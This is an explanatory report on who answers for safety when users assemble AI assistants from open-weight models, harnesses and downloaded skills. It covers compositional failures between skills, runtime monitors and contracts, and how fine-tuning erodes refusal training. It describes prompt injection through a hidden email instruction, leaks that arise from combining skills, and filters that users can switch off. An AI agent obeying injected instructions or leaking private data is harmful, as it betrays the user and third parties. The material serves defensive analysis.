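# Who answers for alignment when end users assemble their own AI systems

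## The parts of a self-assembled AI system and who controls each

A self-assembled AI system is an AI assistant that its user has built from parts that other people made. Most people use AI as a finished product. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model, runs it on its own servers and sells access through an app. But several developers publish their models for anyone to download. A user with an ordinary computer can download a version of such a model that a stranger has altered, load it into a program that lets it take actions, and connect it to an inbox and a hard disk. The person who chooses and joins the parts, usually for their own use, is the *assembler*, and each part is a *component*.

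A company that sells a finished assistant can test it as a whole, monitor its behavior and change it later. With a self-assembled system, those jobs fall to people who may not know of one another. The nonprofit Partnership on AI and the code-hosting company GitHub held a workshop on this chain of suppliers in April 2024. The workshop led to Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which treats model developers, adapters, hosting services and application builders as separate actors and cites studies suggesting that this division can leave no one taking responsibility.

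### The components

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The *base model* is the model as its original developer released it. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

Open-weight models are not always open source, though people often call them that. Most developers who publish a model's weights do not publish its training data or training code. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) reserves the name open-source AI for models released with their weights, their training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built it. Its example is Olmo, from the research institute Ai2. Because Ai2 published everything, researchers could add new facts to the training data and observe how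 the model memorised or forgot them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, adds that Meta's Llama models do not usually count as open source because their licences carry restrictive conditions. With open weights alone, an assembler can run and change a model but cannot find out where its behaviour came from.

There are often other people between the base model's developer and the assembler. A *modifier* is someone other than the original developer who changes the weights, usually by training the model further on new data. Both this training and the resulting model are called a *fine-tune*. An *adapter* is a small file that holds such a change and loads on top of the base model. Most adapters use a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For each large grid of weights it changes, a LoRA adapter stores two thin grids, and the software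 multiplies them together and adds the product to the original. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and thin grids 16 wide, the adapter stores about 131,000 numbers, while a full fine-tune would store 16.8 million. A *merge* combines the weights of several models or adapters, for instance by averaging them.

*Quantisation* means storing the weights at lower numerical precision. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which many home computers can hold in memory. A *redistributor* copies or converts someone else's model, for example by quantising it, and publishes the result.

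The parts described so far only turn text into text. To build an assistant that can act, the assembler also needs a *harness*, the program around the model that controls the model's input, memory and available actions. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists four parts of a harness: a loop, tools, context management and guardrails. In the loop, the harness sends the model a request with some background. The model replies with text, which may name a *tool* (a function that does something such as reading mail or running a command on the computer). The harness runs the tool, appends the result and sends everything back, repeating this until the model returns a final answer.

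A *skill* teaches the assistant a particular task. Anthropic devised the common format for skills and then released it as an open standard. API Evangelist's *Agent Skills* describes a skill in this format as a folder with a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts. The harness loads the full contents only when a task needs them. The standard is very short, and the programmer Simon Willison found it "quite heavily under-specified" (Willison 2025, *Agent Skills*). The last component, *memory*, is whatever the system keeps from one session to the next. In OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own machines, the agent writes memory to the user's disk as plain text files, according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*.

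### A running example

Nora is a freelance translator who wants an assistant on her own computer. She chooses a hobbyist's fine-tune of an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Other users praise the fine-tune for its prose, and she downloads a 4-bit copy that a redistributor has published. She runs it in an open-source agent program like OpenClaw. She also downloads three skills, each by a different author, for sorting invoices, booking appointments and summarising web pages. She gives the assistant access to her email and her documents folder, and lets it keep a memory.

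Nora has trained nothing and written no code. Seven outside parties supplied the model, its two later versions, the harness and the skills, and none of them knows that her system exists. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort the people who use open-weight models into four tiers by skill and resources. Nora belongs in the lowest tier, ordinary users who do not modify weights. They stress that the tiers interact, since ordinary users can download models that better-equipped users have altered. Their main concern is malicious use, which Nora does not intend. Her case is closer to what Partnership on AI calls reckless use, harm that stems from "misguided or uninformed actions", although "reckless" seems harsh for someone who followed the instructions.

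### Four places where safety can sit

Safety measures can be built into the model's weights, the filters around it, the harness's permissions, and the hosting company's service.

Safety in the weights comes from training. Developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly and to refuse harmful requests. In some cases they also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The results are stored in the model file and work without anything else running.

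Filters are separate programs that inspect a model's inputs and outputs and block what they classify as harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates them very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Permissions limit what the system can do, without judging any text. A harness can withhold a tool, require the user's approval before an action, or confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area from which it cannot reach the rest of the machine. For example, an assistant with no means of sending email cannot send any, even if its model tries to.

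The service run by the company behind a hosted model is easy to overlook because users rarely see it. Under the EU AI Act, that company is usually the *provider*, the party that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. It can monitor traffic, ban accounts and replace the model for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that the company can neither add protections nor revoke access after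 release.

When Nora runs her model at home, she no longer uses the provider's service, so she also loses the filters that run on its servers. OpenClaw's *Local models* warns that "local models skip provider-side filters". Nora could install a substitute, such as the classifier in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, an open-weight model that developers can run to screen content. Casper and colleagues object that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable such filters. This is a serious weakness against a malicious user, but in Nora's case the more likely problem is that she never turns a filter on.

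In a self-assembled system, the harness takes over some filtering from the model provider. Chat models rely on special markers to tell the user's words from the system's, and some home servers treat a marker that an attacker has typed into a web page as real. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* explains that OpenClaw strips these markers from outside text before the model receives it, and that OpenAI and Anthropic do this themselves for their hosted models.

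The system still has permissions when Nora runs it at home, but she now sets them, and much depends on the program's defaults. OpenClaw's *Security* describes cautious defaults for who can reach the agent. An ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same machine, and on most chat channels a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer. Users can also run a command that audits their settings. The defaults for what the agent may do are much looser. OpenClaw's *Trust model* confirms that commands run on the user's computer without approval prompts, which the maintainers call an intentional choice for a single trusted operator, and OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* adds that sandboxing is off until the user turns it on.

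The remaining part is the weights. Tse and colleagues write that after release "safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply". This is right from the developer's side, but Nora can rebuild filters and permissions for herself. The statement also slightly overstates how much she can rely on the developer's safety training, because the model reached her through a fine-tuner and a redistributor. Tse and colleagues note that harmless, commonly used training data can erode a model's safeguards.

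### Assembling around a hosted model

Nora could keep everything else and change only the model. Many providers offer an API (application programming interface), which would let her harness send requests to a model on the provider's servers. The provider's filters, monitoring and bans would then apply again, and the weights would be the ones the provider tested. But her clients' documents would leave her computer, and the provider could update or retire the model without her consent.

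The rest of her system stays as it was. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and cautions that a poorly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can expose even a well-trained model. Anthropic trains its models to recognise attacks and monitors live traffic for them, but still asks customers to think carefully about which tools, data and permissions they give an agent. With a hosted model, the provider therefore regains control of three of the four places (weights, filters and service), while the assembler still controls the permissions.

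The distinction between models run at home and hosted models is not always sharp. A third company may run an open-weight model on its own servers, and Partnership on AI observes that such a host can monitor use much as an application developer can. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can also override its guardrails. OpenClaw's documentation includes a configuration that uses a hosted model first and a local one as the fallback. With those settings, an outage at the provider would switch the assistant from a model behind the provider's filters to one that lacks them, with no new decision by the user.

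### Alignment and security

These systems can have alignment failures and security failures. *Alignment* concerns whether what a system tries to do matches what its user and developers intend. *Security* concerns whether an outsider can subvert it. If Nora asks her assistant to tidy her inbox and it deletes unpaid invoices, that is an alignment failure, with no attacker involved. If an incoming email contains hidden instructions to forward her last ten messages to a stranger, and the assistant follows them, that is a security failure caused by an attack called prompt injection.

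*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) similarly distinguishes unintentional failures from deliberate attacks, using an analogy from computer networks. A checksum, a short number computed from a message, reveals accidental damage in transit, but it doesn't protect against an adversary, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Likewise, a test that an assistant passes on ordinary tasks may reveal little about how it would handle a deliberate attack.

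Training helps with both, but unevenly. In OpenClaw's account of a contest with 272,000 attacks on agents, success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers counted an attack as successful only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so attacks that don't require concealment may succeed more often. In published work, attackers who adapt to a defence have had success rates above 80%. OpenClaw's figures also cover only hosted models, and smaller or older models remain markedly easier to steer. OpenClaw's maintainers consider a small model usually fine for plain chat with trusted input. They advise against using one for an agent that has tools or reads an untrusted inbox, and Nora's assistant does both.

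### Who controls what

The table sets out the position for each of Nora's components, with a hosted model for comparison.

| Component | Who made it | Who can test it | Who can change it after release | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The original developer | The developer before release; then anyone with the hardware | Anyone, in their own copy | Nobody completely; the developer or hosting site can remove the download |
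| Fine-tune, adapter or merge | A modifier, here a hobbyist | The modifier and anyone who downloads it | Anyone, in their own copy | As for the base model |
| Quantised copy | A redistributor | The redistributor and anyone who downloads it | Anyone, in their own copy | As for the base model |
| Harness | The program's maintainers | The maintainers; Nora, for her own settings | The maintainers, through updates; Nora, through settings or code | The maintainers can stop publishing it; Nora's copy still runs |
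| Tools and access | Tool developers; Nora grants the access | The tool developers; Nora, for her own set-up | The tool developers; Nora, by changing permissions | Nora; the email company can also cut the connection |
| Skills | Three separate authors | The authors, the marketplace and anyone who reads the files | The authors, in the published version; Nora, in hers | The marketplace can delist them; Nora must delete her copies |
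| Memory | The agent, from Nora's conversations and other material | Nora | Nora and the agent | Nora |
| Hosted model | The provider | The provider in full; outsiders through the API | The provider, for all users at once | The provider |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removing a download a significant barrier to casual users, though determined users can find a copy elsewhere. Removal doesn't affect the file already on Nora's disk.

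Skills and memory change more easily than anything else in the table. OpenClaw can pick up an edited skill file on the agent's next turn, and its maintainers tell users to treat skill folders as trusted code and restrict who can modify them. Memory is designed to change, and a background process that is on by default moves some of the agent's notes into long-term storage. If Nora saves a rule there, such as never sending mail without asking, it is only a note for the model to read. Memory "does not enforce policy", in OpenClaw's words, so a firm limit belongs in the approval settings or the sandbox.

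The table has no row for the assembled system. Nora made it, and only she can test it, because this exact combination exists on only one computer. Testing the combination matters because of *compositional failure*, which is unsafe behaviour that appears only when components that are each safe alone act together.

### What it means to answer for a system

Answering for a system can mean preventing harm, repairing a fault, or paying compensation. Discussions of AI often treat these as the same thing, but in a self-assembled system they can fall to different people. Suppose the email with the hidden instruction arrives, and the ten messages that Nora's assistant forwards include a client's confidential contract.

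Several people could have prevented this. The developer could have trained the model to resist such instructions better, the hobbyist could have checked whether the fine-tune weakened that resistance, and the harness maintainers could have turned approvals on by default. Nora could have required her own approval before any message went out, which was probably the easiest of these measures.

Nora's system is harder to repair than a hosted product. Someone has to work out which component failed, and Nora's evidence is a log on her own machine. If the fault is in the fine-tune, the hobbyist has to be willing to correct it, the redistributor has to compress the corrected version, and Nora has to hear about it and install it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt their updates.

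Compensation is for the client, who has suffered a loss whether or not anyone fixes the problem. According to the same report, it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues add that accountability is harder to establish because models often pass through many parties in several jurisdictions. In *Responsibility follows control*, the software developer Dries Buytaert (2026) thinks it is easier to decide who should answer for harm after it happens than what governments should require beforehand. Even after the harm, it is hard to decide who should compensate Nora's client. The model's developer may be able to pay but had no say in how Nora used the model, the hobbyist may be anonymous and have no money, and the client has dealt only with Nora.

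## Why parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together

The makers of Nora's components could each test their own part, and her assistant could still fail in a way none of those tests would show. Security engineers have known about such compositional failures for decades. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to McCullough's 1988 result that two systems that each keep information secret can leak it once someone connects them. Researchers later screened 13 million pairs of Android apps for leaks that arise only between apps. In 2026, researchers gave the problem a simple mathematical treatment for AI agents and began to measure it in experiments.

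### Spera's theorem

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a system by its *capabilities*, the things it can do, and by rules under which some capabilities produce others. Each rule, called a *hyperedge*, has a set of preconditions and a set of results, and applies only when all the preconditions are present. A travel assistant, for example, can work out the best price only when it has the customer's profile, the available flights and the available hotels. An ordinary network diagram, in which each arrow connects one item to one other, can show that all three are required only by adding artificial nodes.

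The *closure* of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A. The analyst computes it by starting with A, firing every rule whose preconditions are all present, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. The analyst also draws up a list F of forbidden capabilities. A is safe if its closure contains nothing on that list (cl(A) ∩ F = ∅).

Spera's theorem is that two sets can each be safe while their union is unsafe. The proof is a single example with three capabilities and one rule, and it fits Nora's assistant. Suppose her invoice skill can read her private mail but cannot send anything, and her appointment skill can send messages to outside addresses but cannot read the mail. Write *r* for reading private mail, *s* for sending to outside addresses, and *l* for leaking private mail, which is forbidden. The one rule is that *r* and *s*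 together produce *l*. Then:

- cl({r}) = {r}, which is safe
- cl({s}) = {s}, which is safe
- cl({r, s}) = {r, s, l}, which is unsafe

The invoice skill alone leaves the mail on Nora's computer, and the appointment skill alone has nothing private to send. When she installs both, the model can copy text from one skill's output into the other's input.

A test of the invoice skill examines cl({r}), and a test of the appointment skill examines cl({s}). The rule fires in neither, so making either test more careful would not reveal the leak. A tester could prevent it only by assuming the worst about which skills will be combined, for instance by rejecting every skill that can send data because another might read private files. But a scanner that Wang and colleagues ran on 1,520 published skills detected outbound network access in 70.5% of them, so this policy would reject most of them. The problem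 would not arise if every rule had just one precondition, because anything reachable from two sets together would then be reachable from one of them alone.

In the model, removing a capability never makes a safe set unsafe, because a smaller set cannot satisfy any rule that the larger set did not. So Nora could uninstall a skill without a new check. Every unsafe set therefore contains a minimal unsafe core, which becomes safe when any one member is removed. Here the core is {r, s}, and Nora can repair her system by giving up either capability.

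This property holds because everything in the model is an ability to do something. Real assistants also contain safeguards, such as a filter or a prompt that asks for approval, and removing one can make a safe system unsafe. Nora can rely on the result when she uninstalls a skill, but not when she switches off a safeguard.

### How much the theorem establishes

Spera calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and claims no mathematical novelty for it. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), proves that the model is equivalent to a basic form of Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. In such a language, two collections of facts can together yield a conclusion that neither yields alone, and Spera acknowledges that the link between rules of this kind and classical logic is old. The theorem means that certifying components one at a time gives developers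 no formal guarantee about the assembled system.

Some of the other results in the original paper need more caution. One is the claim that each added capability brings diminishing returns, which the paper's own counterexample contradicts. Adding *s* to an empty set makes one capability reachable, while adding it to {r} makes two. The safety theorem does not depend on this claim.

To find out how common joint dependencies are, Spera examined 900 trajectories (records of the steps in a task) from two public benchmarks for agents that use several tools. Of these, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once (47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other). Most of these dependencies are presumably harmless, like the travel assistant's price calculation. The figure relies partly on an automatic rule for spotting dependencies, and one team processed both datasets.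 Spera planned to repeat the work on two more benchmarks but reported no results from them.

Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring danger. They took skills from ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw users, labelled each with up to eight capabilities, and defined ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files plus sending data out. The 651 skills that contained no forbidden combination on their own form 211,575 pairs, and 22.25% of those pairs contained one. This overstates the risk, because the labels came from simple text matching. A single human reviewer, who had already seen the verdicts of two AI models, audited 200 of the flagged cases and confirmed only about 18% as real risks, after weighting by how common each combination was. From this, the researchers project that at most about 7% of all pairs are real risks. Using a different method, *Detecting Insecure Compositions of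 Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found 612 insecure combinations among 13,598 skills that ClawHub had marked as clean.

A risky combination of skills makes harm possible, but the model largely determines whether the assistant causes it. Wang and colleagues sent the same dangerous request to six models and varied only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with the risky pair, so the risky pair did not make them more willing. Nora's model is a hobbyist's fine-tune that nobody has tried with these skills.

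A list of capabilities may also miss some dangerous combinations. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) distinguishes three ways skills can cross a boundary together. One is the flow of capabilities that Spera models. In the other two, a skill's output serves as a sign that something is legitimate, or as evidence that someone has approved it. Suppose Nora's web-page skill summarises a page as "the customer has confirmed the new bank details", and her invoice skill takes that as confirmation. The assistant has no new capability, but it now uses an existing one because of what a stranger wrote on a web page.

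### Safe updates that failed together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, tested running agents that improve themselves by revising parts of their own harness after each task. The revised parts were memory, prompts (here, standing instructions), skills and tools. Nora's assistant revises only its memory, but she changes the other parts herself, so the same interactions could arise. The experiments involved no attacker. The updates came from published self-improvement methods applied to ordinary tasks, and every agent ran on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

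The researchers illustrate the problem with a bank account. One update to an agent's prompt adds Bob to a group of authorised people. Another update, to its memory, adds a bank account to those the group may use. Each change is harmless on its own, but together they give Bob access to the account.

For each request, Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with neither update, with each update alone, and with both. They included a pair of updates only if the original agent was safe and each update alone left it safe and able to do the task. They counted a compositional failure when the agent with both updates broke a safety rule and its tool calls and their effects showed that the violation appeared only with both updates active. Each update had therefore passed a test on the same request, with the same model and in the same environment, which is a stricter test than the author of a downloaded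 skill could normally run.

They then tested sets of three updates in all eight possible combinations. A set was eligible only if every smaller combination was safe and still useful.

| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Pairs that failed | Eligible triples | Triples that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Too few to analyse | – |
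| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The 18 failing triples would have passed a test of every component and every pair.

The failure rates are much less informative than the fact that failures occurred, because the rates depend on how the researchers selected the pairs. All the AgentDojo requests were variants of one task, calculating a refund, and the pool of updates held one memory, nine prompts and one tool. The 157 eligible pairs therefore reuse a handful of updates in slightly different situations, and the 22 failures may have only a few distinct causes. Agent Security Bench covered 47 tasks across ten professional roles, and its failure rate was about a ninth of AgentDojo's, but the researchers gave each agent a tool capable of a consequential action, such as shutting down a system, on tasks that did not authorise its use. Agent-SafetyBench had only 11 eligible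 pairs, of which 2 failed, so the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 2% to 52%.

The failures could also be due to chance. A language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent that occasionally errs at random could pass the first three runs and fail the fourth. Inspecting the tool calls reduces this problem, though repeating each configuration many times would give stronger evidence. And since all the experiments used one model, they cannot show whether a more capable model would avoid these failures, or whether Nora's much smaller one would have more of them. The experiments do provide good evidence on whether such failures occur, which Zhang and colleagues state was their aim. They did not aim to estimate how often the failures occur in deployed systems.

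### The cost of testing every combination

An assembler might respond by testing every combination. Zhang and colleagues count the combinations for three types of component: memories, instructions (prompts and skills together) and tools. Suppose an assistant has ten of each, and a combination contains one component from each of two or three types. There are three ways to choose two types, and each gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, for a total of 300. There are also 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 triples. Each of these 1,300 combinations would need testing on many different requests.

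Every change also means more combinations to check. One new memory can combine with any of the ten instructions, any of the ten tools, or any of the 100 instruction-and-tool pairs, which adds 120 combinations. With twenty components of each type, the total rises to 9,200. These counts leave out combinations within a type, such as two of Nora's skills. If any group of two or more of the original thirty components might matter, there are over a billion combinations.

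In Spera's model, this expense would mostly disappear. Every subset of a safe set is safe, so a single calculation on everything Nora has installed would cover all the smaller combinations. Testing a real assistant with everything installed is less conclusive, because the assistant uses different components for different requests and the tests cover only the combinations it uses during them. A saved memory may go unused in every test, then be used months later in the same task as a new tool.

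For this reason, Zhang and colleagues check combinations while the agent is working. Their monitor records which components have acted together. When a component changes, a small language model predicts which nearby components in that record it could plausibly interact with. When the monitor detects during a task that every component in a recorded or predicted combination has come into use, a safety checker examines the agent's next action before it takes effect.

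The table compares the monitor with checking every action and with two earlier methods, SHE and HarnessLens, which test the harness after an update.

| Method | Failures left on AgentDojo (of 157 pairs) | Agent-SafetyBench (of 11) | Agent Security Bench (of 1,243) | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 22 | 2 | 19 | – |
| Check every action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 81–140 seconds |
| SHE: re-test the whole harness | 6 | 1 | 5 | 77–138 seconds |
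| HarnessLens: test selected changes | 8 | 1 | 5 | 17–34 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues' monitor | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20–33 seconds |

The monitor ran its safety checker on between 20% and 34% of the agents' actions, and the agents completed slightly more tasks than when the checker ran on every action. On AgentDojo, making the monitor search more of its record for possible interactions raised the share of actions checked from 34% to 48% but caught no more failures.

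These results depend on a checker that applied each benchmark's own definition of a safety violation, the same definition the researchers used to score the agents. The experiment therefore shows that the monitor picks the right moments to check, provided that something can then recognise an unsafe action. Nora has no such definition for her inbox and would need a general-purpose checker, which would make mistakes of its own. The monitor also needed between 82 and 185 extra test runs for each update, which is a lot of testing for someone who has just downloaded a skill for booking appointments.

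### Guarantees that survive assembly

Since nobody can test every combination, it would help if a component came with a guarantee that still held after someone joined it to other parts. Software engineers have a tool for this, the *assume-guarantee contract*, which pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about what the component will do if the assumption is true. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example of a refund agent that guarantees to stay within the authorised limit, assuming a separate policy service supplies valid authorisation. Formally, if A is the set of behaviours that meet the assumption and G is the set that meet the guarantee, a component fulfils its contract when each of its possible behaviours is in G or outside A.

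Contracts compose when one component guarantees what another assumes. The author of Nora's invoice skill might guarantee that her mail stays on her computer, assuming that no other component sends the skill's output elsewhere. An accurate contract for the appointment skill would state that the skill sends text from the assistant to outside addresses. A program could compare the two contracts and report the conflict before Nora ran either skill. The separate tests missed the problem because neither required anyone to write down what the skill assumed about the rest of the system.

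Language models are never perfectly reliable, so the guarantees have to be probabilities. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of checks on an agent's plan, its surroundings and its physical actions, where each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If each guarantee holds in 99% of cases, all three hold together in at least 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 97% of cases, even if the failures are related. But this bound falls as parts are added, and for thirty guarantees of 99% it is only 70%.

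This position paper sketches an architecture and acknowledges some difficulties with it. Under a classical contract, the guarantee is void if an assumption is false. The probabilities also apply only to the model they were estimated on, so anyone who replaces the model has to estimate them again from new runs. A company might re-estimate them before each release, but Nora can swap her fine-tune for another in a few minutes, and every number attached to her other components would then be out of date.

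Guarantees hold up better when a program outside the model enforces them. Xiao and colleagues built software that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of contracts and blocks any that would break one. On customer-service tasks in seven fields, the share of forbidden requests that the agent correctly blocked rose from 32% to 98%, while its success on permitted tasks went from 91% to 90%. When they substituted a weaker model, agents that only had the rules in their prompt fell from 94% to 45% on the safety measure, but agents whose calls were checked stayed at 98%, because the model plays no part in the check.

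The method cannot detect anything outside the tool calls. Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded prompt-injection attacks, and 82% of those their software missed involved no malicious tool call, for instance because the attacker only wanted to distract the agent or alter its written answer. The rest used values that looked legitimate. Their contracts also govern one agent's conduct as a whole. The researchers can detect conflicting rules, but they describe their work as only "a first step" towards composing contracts for separate parts.

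Another approach is to choose rules that combining parts cannot weaken. *ChainCaps* (2026) describes a system in which every piece of data carries a set of permissions. When a tool combines several pieces, the result keeps only the permissions they all share. If Nora's mail may not go to outside addresses, neither may a summary of it, however many skills have handled the text. The drawback is that the software has to track what influenced each piece of text. Once private mail is in the model's context, the software must treat what the model writes from that context as private too, so it may block a harmless reply until someone grants an exception.

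Simpler rules can apply directly to sets of permissions. *AgentCap* (2026) includes a way to declare two permissions mutually exclusive and a program that looks for policies that interact badly before anyone deploys the agent. Wang and colleagues propose a check at installation that adds up the capabilities of all installed skills and warns the user, or refuses the installation, if a new skill would complete a forbidden combination. The check takes less than a millisecond. It can catch only the ten combinations on its list, and only if the capability labels are right, but that would be enough to warn Nora about her invoice and appointment skills.

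All of these checks require knowing the whole set of components. Authors can supply accurate labels and contracts for their own components, but none of them has the full list of what Nora has installed. She is unlikely to compare contracts by hand, so the harness is the natural place to run the checks. Its maintainers would then help prevent failures between components they did not write.

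## What fine-tuning, merging and compression do to a model's trained safety

A check at installation compares the labels on Nora's components, but it relies on her model still behaving as its original developer trained it to. The hobbyist who fine-tuned the model and the redistributor who compressed it did not intend to change its safety training, but researchers have repeatedly found that further training on harmless data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. The effect varies widely between models, and some fine-tuned models refuse more than the original did.

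### How harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning repeats one small step many times. The software takes a question from the training data and computes the probability the model assigns to the desired answer. It then computes a *gradient*, the direction in which to shift each weight to make that answer more probable, and shifts the weights slightly that way. Formally, training minimises the average of −log P(y | x) over the questions x and answers y in the dataset. If the dataset teaches prose style, this formula does not measure refusals. But refusals depend on the same weights, so they can weaken while the training appears to go well. Training a LoRA adapter can weaken them in the same way.

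*Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat both answered more harmful requests after being fine-tuned on popular, harmless datasets. The loss of safety was smaller than after training on harmful data, according to the same researchers' 2024 policy brief for Stanford HAI, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*.

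Researchers usually measure the loss of safety by sending a model several hundred harmful requests. A second model classifies each answer as refusal or compliance, and the share of requests the first model complies with is its harmfulness score, or *attack success rate*. Researchers can learn little from these tests about other kinds of safety, such as whether an assistant obeys instructions hidden in an email.

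One explanation for the loss is that safety training is shallow. It mainly changes how a reply begins, and a model that has written "I cannot" will usually go on to refuse. In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about telecommunications and compared it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with the pre-trained version, which has had no safety training. On harmful requests, the two models assigned very different probabilities to the first few tokens and similar ones to the rest. Fine-tuning may therefore only need to disturb the opening words to weaken a model's safety. The comparison shows that the trained safety is concentrated in those words, but it doesn't prove that fine-tuning does its damage there.

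Another explanation is that harmless and harmful training push the weights in partly the same direction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained a model on harmful answers and recorded the direction V in which its weights moved. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, a general instruction dataset. At each step t they computed ⟨θₜ − θ₀, V⟩, which measures how far the weights θ had moved along V since the start. While this distance rose from 0 to about 6, the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The distance then grew more slowly, but the safety score dropped below 1. A hobbyist who tested the model early in training could conclude that it was safe and then train it too long.

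Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, looked for a related signal in published models, with less success. They measured the direction in a model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In small models, fine-tuning moved the weights almost at right angles to this direction, and shifts in the direction itself poorly predicted how much worse the model became. The two results are compatible because the teams measured different directions. But Nora cannot yet tell from a fine-tune's weights alone whether it is safe, so someone has to test its answers.

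### Which training data does the damage

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model both became substantially more harmful after fine-tuning on each of two harmless datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. The researchers saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each of five passes through the dataset. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. They tested 150 checkpoints, giving each one 440 harmful requests.

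Repeating the same fine-tuning did not always give the same result. After four passes over Dolly, one Llama model complied with 73% of the requests and another, which differed only in its seed, complied with 82%. A single model's score also changed when the researchers repeated the test, and it changed more after fine-tuning. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. If one fine-tune scores a few points better than another on a single run, the difference may be luck.

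The absolute scores are a poor guide to what happens to a model with strong safety training. The researchers describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their download links lead to the plain pre-trained versions, which would have had little safety training to lose.

In their most useful experiment, a control, they had the Llama model answer the training questions itself and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The questions, software and settings stayed the same, but the model lost far less of its safety. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from new content or a new style in the answers, and much less from training itself.

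Some examples in harmless datasets damage safety more than others, and He and colleagues (2024) found that the most damaging were disproportionately lists, bullet points and maths questions. In October 2026, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues extended this work to a dataset of normal size in *Follow the Gradient*. They computed a compressed gradient for each of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, and compared it with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers. They then removed the 20% of examples that would push a model most strongly towards the unsafe answers, and fine-tuned three small models on the rest.

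Under a strong automated attack, the success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. The paper's headline figure of 22% is the relative reduction for Qwen. When a language model read the examples and removed the 20% it rated least safe, Qwen's rate fell only to 47.3%. A hobbyist who carefully reads a training set would probably miss the damaging examples too. The removed data included failed attempts to run code, simple programming tasks and arithmetic told as a story. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers may teach a model to comply at once, but stress that this is only a possibility.

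The telecommunications experiments used the model closest in size to Nora's. Djuhera and colleagues started from the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Before fine-tuning, it gave harmful answers to 5.5% of 125 dangerous questions about phone networks. Fine-tuning it separately on three datasets, one of which contained only 80 questions, raised that rate to between 16% and 22%. This was roughly three to four times the original rate, but the model still handled about four in five requests safely.

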